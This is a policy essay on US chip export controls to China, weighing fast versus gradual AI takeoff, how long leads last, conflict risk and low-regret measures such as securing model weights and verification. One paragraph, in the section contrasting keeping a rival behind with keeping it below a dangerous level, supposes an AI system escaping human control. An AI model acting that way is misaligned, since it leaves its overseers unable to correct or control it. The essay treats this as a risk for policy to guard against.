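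Factories still need chips to run AI models, so a shortage could limit how much AI Chinese factories use. Chinese laboratories have responded by making their models more efficient. Chan describes designs that use only part of a model for each token, and less precise number formats that shrink the model but reduce its quality somewhat. American companies use similar methods, so these savings reduce China's disadvantage only where its laboratories have gone further.

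Countries with no chance of leading have the most to gain if adoption matters more than invention. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal writes that India, Japan, the Gulf states and others hope that using AI well will matter at least as much as developing it. He warns that they might never catch up if AI systems begin to improve themselves rapidly.

### The assumption that a lead endures

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) criticises strategists for the "durable lead assumption", the belief that a temporary burst of speed can produce a technological gap that rivals can't quickly close. He is responding to the argument that countries should drop safety rules to stay ahead, but the criticism applies to any policy that accepts lasting downsides for a temporary advantage.

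The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one in a popular ranking of chatbots fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On a common test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had around ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri attributes the convergence to cheaper computation, open publication, leaks, and researchers taking their knowledge to new employers.

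Like the percentages reported in 2026, these exaggerate how much the gap closed. The lag has averaged seven months since 2023, which suggests that American companies keep renewing a short lead rather than losing it.

A short lead can still be worth a lot. Abiri accepts that weakening safety rules might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence. But he thinks racing gives rivals the same dangerous capabilities a few months later, so a country that races accepts permanent risks for a temporary gain. His argument is much stronger if takeoff is gradual, because in a fast takeoff a few months might be all the leader needs.

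### Chip controls over two years and over ten

China can do little in the next two years to replace the chips it is denied, but it might build a competitive industry in ten. One reason is that chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's best AI chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and took more than four years to start production there. China also can't buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so its factories have to make repeated passes with older machines, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away.

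Huawei will produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Suppose Nvidia's output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for AI chips as a whole. To reach half of Nvidia's output in two years, Huawei would have to increase its own about ninefold a year. Over ten years, it would need to grow 3.2-fold a year, which is still very fast, but China would also have more time to develop the memory and machines it lacks.

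If takeoff starts within two years or so, the outcome will depend on who gets the chips that existing factories can make, because new factories will come too late to matter. This weakens the common objection that chip controls push China to build its own industry, since an industry that matures in 2036 can't help China in a contest that ends in 2029. Subsidies for new American factories would do little to win that contest for the same reason.

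Over a longer period, the direct effect of selling or withholding a chip fades. Even if the world's supply of AI computing power grew by only 50% a year, a shipment as large as the entire 2026 supply would equal less than 2% of the supply in 2036. By then the chips would also be obsolete. The sale would have a more lasting effect on the chip industries, because it might have helped Nvidia pay for research or deprived Huawei of customers.

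### Whether controls hasten Chinese self-sufficiency

China wanted its own chip industry long before the current controls. Its two largest chip manufacturers date from the 1990s and 2000, and in 2014 the government set out to lead the world in every major part of the industry by 2030. But Chan says two rounds of American restrictions greatly increased the effort. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC's factories, and the Biden administration restricted AI chips and chip-making equipment in 2022 and 2023. Chinese leaders then made self-sufficiency a priority for the whole supply chain.

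Chinese companies supplied 41% of China's AI chips in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of that market. The change is weaker evidence of growth in Chinese chip production than it looks, because export controls took Nvidia's best chips off the Chinese market. Chinese companies would have gained share even if they had made no more chips than before.

Production plans are more informative. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its smaller competitor Cambricon plans to make 500,000. Huawei's manufacturing partners and other Chinese chipmakers want to increase their advanced production fivefold within one to two years. Chinese laboratories are also adapting their software to Chinese chips, and Huawei has made its latest chips more compatible with CUDA, the software developers use to program Nvidia chips. Developers who switch may not return even if the United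 States lifts the controls.

Limits on chips give Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while limits on chip-making machines stop it from making enough chips to serve them. So for the next few years, the limits on machines probably matter more. But over ten years, the extra customers could help pay for the factories and machines that China lacks.

Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up Chinese chip-making in the medium and long term. He would keep them, but wants the US government to focus mostly on American AI. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, reported a similar view from Chinese analysts, who thought tighter controls could partly limit access to advanced computing power, while demand for affordable AI services could speed up the shift to domestic chips. The article appeared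 in the state-run Global Times, which has an interest in persuading Americans that controls backfire, so its acknowledgement of short-term harm is more persuasive than its prediction about domestic chips.

### The case for selling chips

Someone who expects gradual progress can conclude that the United States should sell chips widely, including some to China. Sales pay for American research and keep foreign developers using American chips, programming software, cloud services and AI models. If the contest lasts for decades, having the rest of the world depend on these products could be worth more than keeping China a few months further behind.

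David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, argued in an August 2025 post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), that "Doomer narratives" of a rapid takeoff had been wrong. He said the prediction had been that the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, he argued, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different skills. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quoted his description of five major American companies "vigorously competing" at the frontier and his caveat that this could change.

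He had good evidence that a rapid takeoff had not happened, but we can infer much less from it about whether one will. Companies could keep overtaking one another until AI did most of the research, and whichever was ahead at that point might pull away. A year after his post, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. Competition among American companies also does not show that it is safe to sell chips to China.

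*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, largely convinced Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that selling China less powerful chips helps national security. His argument is that the sales would keep China dependent on the United States and stop it from developing alternatives. Nvidia would also make a great deal of money from them.

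### What the administration decided

*Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) recounts that the Trump administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025, then three months later let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to comply with American limits. Later that year, the administration agreed to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in exchange for a 25% tariff. A January 2026 rule replaced the presumption that officials would refuse such sales with case-by-case review.

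By 11 May, officials had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, which the Pentagon says both have ties to the Chinese military. An H200 has about as much processing power as an H100, so the approved chips would provide roughly as much compute as everything Huawei makes in 2026.

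Few of the approved chips arrived at first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Sales then grew, but Nvidia stopped shipping in November after selling $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter (Betz 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). If each chip cost $30,000, that would be 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Sales this small are a poor test of whether selling chips keeps China dependent.

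By then Washington was preoccupied with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting restricted Nvidia chips to China. Unnamed officials told Caputo and Curi that Trump had approved action against suspected diversion in May, August and November, and that Lutnick had repeatedly stalled it. A new rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of the gap in the controls on remote use. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres need a licence to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

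The administration still wants to spread American technology. When the Commerce Department's export-control bureau announced the rule, it also promised to promote "the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes (BIS, 2026). The day after Congress published the list of approved sales, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions.

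McGuire expects Congress to go further by the end of 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would write into law, for at least 18 months, the ban on selling Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China. The MATCH Act would stop the Dutch company ASML from exporting to China any of its deep ultraviolet immersion machines, the best chip-making tools China can still buy. An 18-month ban on chips matters most if takeoff is close, while the ban on machines would matter more over a decade because it would slow the industry China is building to replace American chips.

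### The reply from supporters of controls

In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race". Scissors and Wong object in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026) that Washington can't credibly claim to want to win that race while it protects loopholes that help China.

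A more direct reply to Huang is that China will not stay dependent. Its latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the controls, especially for semiconductors. A government that determined could buy American chips while it needs them and stop when its own are good enough. For the next few years, American chips would also mostly add to China's supply rather than replace Huawei's chips, because Chinese factories can't meet the demand.

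Supporters of chip sales can answer that state money builds factories but doesn't make Alibaba or DeepSeek want to use the chips made there. If those companies can get Nvidia chips, they have less reason to help Huawei improve its software. This is plausible, but sales would have to be large to take away most of Huawei's customers, and sales that large would greatly increase China's compute, perhaps just before takeoff.

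Supporters of controls can also argue that the United States has never properly tried them. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, ended up in China. They point out that the value of servers China records as coming from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. But the average prices of servers from Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that many contain AI chips.

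This makes China's progress since 2022 a poor guide to what strict controls would do. It also gives reason to doubt that strict controls could last ten years, since smuggling will continue as long as it is very profitable. Even leaky controls raise the price Chinese companies pay for chips, so they can afford fewer.

### How gradual progress could still bring dominance

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that one side could come to dominate even without a sudden jump in AI. He used "soft takeoff" to mean roughly the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a technological gap that would have taken 30 years to open in the nineteenth century could open in four months to three years, so a lead of a few months might matter a great deal. Takeoff at 100 times the speed is hardly gradual, though,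 since an 80-year industrial revolution would take less than ten months.

Kokotajlo later called one of the key arguments "importantly flawed" in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, and he offered an improved version. Any argument of this kind has to assume that copying speeds up less than invention. If both become 50 times faster, a rival that would have needed 30 years to copy the leader needs seven months, and the technological gap between them is no larger than it was in the nineteenth century.

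A country could also become dominant by growing faster than everyone else, and Forethought has studied whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Take two economies of equal size. AI raises growth in one to 30% a year, while the other grows at 3%. After t years, the first is larger by a factor of

(1.30/1.03)^t

If two economies start at the same size and the leader's grows 30% a year while its rival's grows 3%, the leader's will be ten times as large after 9.9 years. By then it will have grown more than 13-fold, and its rival's by about a third. No large economy has sustained 30% annual growth, but AI and robots that could do most kinds of work might make it possible.

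Spillover greatly changes the result. The table shows what happens if the rival gets the same technology after a delay and then also grows at 30%.

| Delay before the rival grows at 30% | Size of the leader's economy relative to the rival's after ten years |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.15 times |
| 2 years | 1.6 times |
| 5 years | 3.2 times |
| Rival never does | 10.3 times |

If the rival kept today's lag of about seven months, the leader would end up only 15% larger. Partial spillover also slows the divergence. If the rival gained half the extra growth, and so grew 16.5% a year from the start, the leader would need 21 years to become ten times as large as the rival.

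Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither the United States nor China can achieve true technological dominance. The table supports that view as long as methods keep spreading within months. But copying a model does not give a country the chips, robots and power stations it needs to grow at 30% a year. Chip controls could keep a rival's growth low even if the rival had the leader's software. If China solved its chip shortage, its strength in robots and electricity could make it grow faster than the United States.

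A small advantage can also widen if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, for example because more output pays for more chips and robots, which produce more new technology. Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its own economy. The leader starts out 25% larger and growing at 5% a year, while its rival starts out growing at 4%. After 18 years, the leader's economy is ten times its original size and three and a half times its rival's. If they shared all their technology, so that both growth rates depended on their combined output, the leader would stay 25% larger.

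Even an economy ten times the size of its rival's might not give the leader a decisive strategic advantage if the rival has nuclear weapons. The rival would have years to see the gap coming, and could copy the technology, find allies or sabotage the leader's industry. However, it would find the leader's growth harder to deter than an attack, because there might be no single year in which that growth became intolerable.

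Selling technology abroad could make a country richer while reducing its chance of dominance. Suppose the leader and its rival start with economies of the same size, and that refusing to sell gives the leader 25% annual growth and the rival 3%. Selling raises these rates to 30% and 15%, because the leader earns more and the rival gets better technology. After ten years of sales, the leader's economy is almost 14 times its original size, instead of about nine times. But it is only 3.4 times as large as its rival's, compared with 6.9 times if the leader had refused to sell.

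## Choosing a compute policy without knowing the speed of takeoff

Selling chips to China could make the United States richer if progress is gradual, but if takeoff is fast, the United States could lose much of its lead when it matters most. Officials have to decide before they know which to expect. They can still work out how each policy would fare in either case, and which decisions they could later undo.

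### Eight worlds

Sullivan, who called in 2022 for the largest possible lead, has since written about how American policy should depend on the course AI takes. In January 2026 he published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* with Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems for the US government. Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that any confident policy rests on unstated answers to three questions:

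1. Will AI advance to superintelligence, or stop for a long time at a level that is impressive but uneven?
2. Is it hard for a rival to catch up after a breakthrough?
3. Is China racing to the frontier, or concentrating on using AI widely and copying American advances later?

Two possible answers to each question give eight worlds. The table summarises what they would have the United States do in each.

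| Can AI reach superintelligence? | Is catching up hard? | If China is racing | If China is not racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | World one: tighten chip controls as far as officials can enforce them | World two: guard the lead and develop AI at a safer pace |
| Yes | No | World three: use chip controls to buy time, unless China has good chips of its own | World four: use a brief lead to strengthen defences |
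| No | Yes | World five: keep chip controls, but don't let them hinder American AI abroad | World six: build on a comfortable lead |
| No | No | World seven: expect little from chip controls and spread American AI abroad | World eight: spread American AI abroad |

In world one, the controls would cover every layer of the chip supply chain, and allies would help stop evasion. The government might also start a second Manhattan Project. In world three, the value of controls depends on why catching up is easy. They are essentially useless if China can make good enough chips, but they still slow its laboratories down if those laboratories rely on theft, distillation or published methods. In world five, controls remain valuable, but other countries' choice of AI supplier matters more than it does in world one. Sullivan and Feldman think controls might do harm only in world seven, where they could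 get in the way of American sales abroad while China copies the technology anyway.

A government unsure which world it is in might decide to keep controls because they help in three of the four worlds where China is racing. That reasoning leaves out the risk of provoking China. Sullivan and Feldman would protect data centres against sabotage in world one, but they don't weigh the chance that controls would make sabotage more likely.

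The worlds also differ in whether superintelligence is possible, but not in how quickly it would arrive. Suppose Chinese laboratories can copy any American advance within six months. If the path from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 15 years, catching up is easy and this is world three. If the path takes six months, the United States reaches superintelligence before China starts on it. Copying is equally easy in both cases, but the second looks much more like world one.

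The three answers also depend on policy. Chip controls make catching up harder, and China will decide whether to race partly by judging how fast AI is improving and how hard it would be to catch up later. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence while China was not racing, China would start racing overnight.

Sullivan's view seems closest to world five. In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan (2026) wrote that the contest with China "has no end date" and that relaxing the controls would give up one of America's most decisive advantages. At a Harvard forum in October, he put the American lead at about six months and warned against staying ahead at the expense of safety, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

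### Keeping a rival behind, or below a dangerous level

The eight worlds are mostly about who is ahead. But some dangers depend on what an AI system can do, whether or not better systems exist. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains why the two kinds of danger call for different policies.

A frontier-relative goal suits a contest over dominance, because military power depends on what the other side has. AI that designs good drones gives a country less of an advantage if its rival's AI designs better ones. A fixed-capability goal is better suited to preventing misuse, because if a terrorist group can use AI to engineer smallpox, a more advanced model in an American laboratory doesn't make the virus any less deadly.

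Chip controls can do well at the first goal and badly at the second. CNAS's *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) projected that by 2027, developers limited to older chips would pay about ten times as much for the same training run, if the controls worked perfectly. As newer chips improved, these developers would fall further behind the frontier. But algorithmic efficiency was doubling every eight or nine months, and each doubling halves the cost of training a given model on the same chips. At that rate, better algorithms would offset a tenfold cost increase in less than two and a half years.

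These improvements also help the leader. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As costs fall, more people can afford to match the best earlier models, while the developers with the most money train better ones. So a leader can keep its advantage even as dangerous capabilities spread.

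Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. She writes that export controls can reduce the number of organisations able to build clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, but are useless against someone with eight chips in a basement.

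She wants governments to prepare during what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. They could, for example, help power companies improve their cybersecurity or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic. Chip controls help against misuse to the extent that they lengthen this buffer.

A fast takeoff would shorten the delay between the leader and its rival reaching a dangerous level of capability. A leader with seven times its rival's compute and the same algorithms gets there nine and a half months earlier if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, but less than three and a half months earlier if it grows a thousandfold. The leader's relative advantage is the same, but hospitals and power companies have only about a third as long to prepare. Several dangers might also arrive at once, in which case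 Toner is not optimistic about our chances.

If the rival has to discover the leader's methods for itself, the delay could be a year or more even in a fast takeoff. Secrecy therefore serves both goals. Better AI can also help defenders, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do. It may help defenders less in biology, because they need factories and stockpiles. Attackers mostly need knowledge, which AI can provide.

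Losing control of AI is also a fixed-capability danger, because a system months behind the best could still be capable enough to escape human control. Toner distinguishes this danger from misuse because people have little experience of adapting to machines smarter than themselves. The leader reaches the dangerous level first, so keeping chips from China does not prevent an American laboratory from losing control of its own AI. Chip controls reduce this danger only if the leader uses the extra time to make its systems safer, or if the countries agree on a limit that also applies to the leader.

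### When controls are worth the risk

A simple calculation shows how likely a fast takeoff has to be before strict chip controls make sense. Suppose they are worth 10 to the United States if takeoff is fast, because they preserve its lead when it matters most. If progress is gradual, they cost 1, in lost sales and a stronger Chinese chip industry. The units are arbitrary. If p is the chance of a fast takeoff, the expected value of controls is

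10p − (1 − p)

This is positive if p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. On these numbers, someone who thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely should still support controls.

Now suppose that, in a fast takeoff, the controls add a 20% chance of a conflict that costs 40. The expected cost of conflict is 8, which reduces the gain from 10 to 2. Controls are then worthwhile only if

2p − (1 − p) > 0

so p has to be more than 1/3.

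The closest survey evidence comes from METR (2025), which asked experts and forecasters how likely effective compute was to start growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' estimate of 20% would be high enough to justify controls if there were no risk of conflict, but the forecasters' 8% would fall just short. Both estimates are well below one in three. However, a threefold speed-up isn't the same as a fast takeoff, and METR surveyed only 18 people.

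The risk of conflict can matter more than the speed of takeoff.

| Chance of conflict that controls add in a fast takeoff | Gain from controls in a fast takeoff | Controls pay if the chance of a fast takeoff is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 9% |
| 10% | 6 | 14% |
| 20% | 2 | 33% |
| 24% | 0.4 | 71% |
| 25% or more | None, or a loss | Never |

Even someone certain of a fast takeoff should oppose the chip controls if they raise the chance of conflict by more than 25 percentage points. Two people who agree about takeoff speed can therefore still disagree about the controls, and they may overlook this if they argue only about how fast AI will improve.

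The calculation should count only the risk of conflict that the controls add. If China would already feel threatened by a seven-to-one disadvantage, raising the ratio to 11 to one might add little danger. If Amodei is right that an even race is the most dangerous kind, controls could reduce the risk. The calculation assumes that controls provoke conflict only in a fast takeoff. If they added the same 20% risk under gradual progress, a fast takeoff would have to be 82% likely to justify them. The added risk is probably much lower under gradual progress, since China would have less reason to attack.

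A government might prefer to wait and impose controls only when a fast takeoff begins. If the chance of a fast takeoff is 20% and there is no risk of conflict, controls imposed now have an expected value of 1.2. Waiting avoids the loss from controls if progress turns out to be gradual, so late controls are better if they still achieve more than 60% of the benefit of early ones. That seems unlikely in a takeoff lasting a year or less, because China would keep the chips it had already bought.

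### Whether large stakes can justify anything

The numbers in the calculation are invented, and assuming larger stakes can change the answer. If the gain from controls is 1,000 instead of 10, controls are worthwhile even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fast takeoff. Sarma and colleagues warn that arguments from catastrophe "can also justify almost any level of precautionary spending". They also point out that the harms of excessive caution are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the research it prevented.

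Large stakes can also justify the opposite policy. If the gain is 1,000 but a conflict would mean a loss of 6,000, a 20% chance of conflict is an expected loss of 1,200, so controls are never worthwhile. Someone who assumes that dominance would bring enormous benefits but war would do only ordinary harm has already decided in favor of controls.

The benefit of controls depends on both the size of the stakes and how much the controls change the odds. Suppose avoiding Chinese dominance is worth 1,000, and controls reduce the chance of Chinese dominance by one percentage point. The gain is then 10. People can use evidence to argue about the size of that reduction, such as the estimate that going from seven to 11 times China's compute adds about two months to the lead, but they would still disagree. If controls reduced the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, the gain would be 1, and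 a fast takeoff would have to be more than 50% likely to justify the controls, even without any risk of conflict.

Sullivan and Feldman recommend starting with the world that seems most likely, testing each policy against it, and then hedging against the worst worlds. They also recommend that the government prepare a plan for each of the eight worlds. Sarma and colleagues put more weight on measures useful in every scenario. This avoids some of the argument over invented probabilities, because a cheap measure that helps in every world is worthwhile however likely each one is.

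### Measures that hold up across takeoff speeds

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed policies for the United States in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues. Each policy had to have low costs or clear benefits even if fears about automated research proved wrong.

Securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is one of the best candidates for a policy that works at any takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, a single theft could erase most of the leader's advantage. In a gradual one, good security still keeps dangerous models from criminals and protects companies' investments. Fist and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that a highly secure data centre for running models would cost $37 million to $50 million as a small prototype, and about $277 million to $345 million at a larger scale. Both are small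 compared with what companies spend on AI. Sullivan and Feldman think secrecy would achieve little in world seven, where it might be better to release safe versions of important models. But securing a model doesn't prevent a company from releasing it later, and nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it.

Better intelligence about rivals also helps however fast takeoff is. It could reveal a Chinese breakthrough or a smuggling network, and prevent a false alarm. Fist and colleagues want American intelligence agencies to combine their work on Chinese AI. They also want CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and staff inside the leading American companies. Knowing what those companies are doing matters as much as knowing what China is doing, because a fast takeoff would probably start in one of them.

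Governments can prepare to verify an agreement without deciding whether to sign one. Inspectors might rerun a small sample of a data centre's work to check it against the owner's declaration, or use power meters to tell training from other uses. Fist and colleagues cite an optimistic estimate that barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods. They propose a contest in which teams receive small clusters of chips, make mock agreements with one another, and win prizes for cheating undetected or catching another team cheating. Some of this technology would be useful even without an agreement. For example, chips that can prove their location would make smuggling harder and exports to friendly countries safer.

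This preparation is urgent. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they all later wanted to, because too many chips would be in unknown places. They also could not prove that a rival had deleted a dangerous model. Counting chips now costs little and keeps it possible to restrain AI later.

Defences against AI-enabled attacks are another safe investment. Fist and colleagues recommend using AI to repair widely used software, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and spending $80 million a year on early detection of new pathogens. These preparations are more urgent if everyone else is close behind the leader, and have more time to work if the gap is longer.

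Their list also includes much tighter controls on chips and chip-making machines, which they estimate could raise the American advantage in compute from about ten to one to well over 100 to one. By the logarithmic formula, that would double the present lead, which they put at eight months. They cite an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add another seven months, bringing the total to almost two years. The longer lead would help with negotiations and defence. But tighter controls don't obviously meet the standard they set, since they could reduce American companies' sales and influence under gradual progress and provoke China under a fast takeoff. The case for the controls depends on how likely each outcome is, unlike the case for protecting model weights.

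### Measures that can backfire

Selling China large numbers of the best chips is the clearest example of a policy whose value depends on takeoff speed. The sales may be beneficial if progress is gradual, but they could be harmful shortly before a fast takeoff because they would give a rival compute when each chip is most valuable.

Publishing the weights of the best models has a similar problem. If AI is improving slowly and rivals can copy everything, publication could persuade the rest of the world to build on American models instead of Chinese ones. In a fast takeoff, it would give away much of the lead and make dangerous capabilities available to everyone. Pilz and colleagues stress that a developer can't undo such a release.

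A national crash programme could also backfire. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might need such a programme in world one. But if progress is gradual, it would take money from adoption, and putting everything into one organisation could end the competition that has kept American companies ahead. Rendall and colleagues see little of the secrecy that would suggest a full race has begun, so an American programme that assumed China was already racing might persuade it to start.

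When a policy might backfire, officials can look for a version that is easier to reverse. For example, they could let approved Chinese companies rent American chips in monitored data centres instead of buying them. American firms would still earn money, and the government could cut off access if takeoff seemed to be starting. But the Chinese companies would keep any models they had already trained. Fist and colleagues report that, according to the White House, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's GB300 chips through cloud services in Thailand. Renting is therefore safer than selling only if officials also limit how much compute each customer can use.

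Refusing to sell chips is easier to reverse than selling them, since the United States can always offer them later. But it isn't fully reversible, because lifting the controls won't undo the factories and better software that Huawei builds with the extra demand.

### What should change a government's mind

Sullivan and Feldman want intelligence agencies to watch how fast frontier AI is advancing, how quickly rivals reproduce new capabilities, and where China is investing. Each of these indicators can be misleading by itself.

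For takeoff speed, Sarma and colleagues suggest two signs that would undermine forecasts of slow progress: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks without help, and AI that does more than half of AI research. Anthropic was about halfway to the second by August 2026. But if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough, AI could do most of the research without causing explosive progress. Officials should also check whether each new model raises research productivity by more than the last, and whether software progress speeds up even when growth in a laboratory's compute does not.

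The lag between American and Chinese models can shrink just because the frontier is moving faster, even if copying hasn't become easier. Officials therefore need to measure the difference in capability as well as the delay. They also need to find out how China caught up. A leading Chinese model trained on Huawei chips would weaken the case for controls, as in world three, while one trained on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips would strengthen the case for enforcing them.

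The clearest sign that China was racing would be a single national project that took over the chips of several companies, especially if their researchers stopped publishing. This would make a lead more valuable but harder to extend safely. If Chinese leaders began to describe American superintelligence as a threat to their survival, or prepared to attack data centres, officials should raise their estimate of the risk of conflict. In the calculation above, a higher risk could be enough to change the result from favouring tighter controls to opposing them, even as a fast takeoff became more likely.

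The more likely an observation is in a fast takeoff than in a gradual one, the more it should raise a government's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff. If the government starts with the experts' estimate of 20% and sees something twice as likely in a fast takeoff, its estimate should rise to one in three, the threshold for controls that carry a 20% risk of conflict. If it starts with the forecasters' 8%, the observation has to be almost six times as likely in a fast takeoff to raise the estimate to that threshold.

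Sarma and colleagues advise against treating these signs as automatic triggers. AI has already passed many tests that once seemed remarkable, and policy hardly changed each time. It is also easier to dispute what a sign means once it has appeared than when it is written down in advance. But a government that reviewed the evidence only once a year could miss most of a fast takeoff. It would do better to hold a review every month or two and decide in advance who could suspend chip sales while officials worked out what had happened.

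The evidence could also support looser controls. If AI had done most of the research at several leading laboratories for a year or two and progress had still not sped up, a fast takeoff would look much less likely. The government could then license more chips for China, starting with rented ones.
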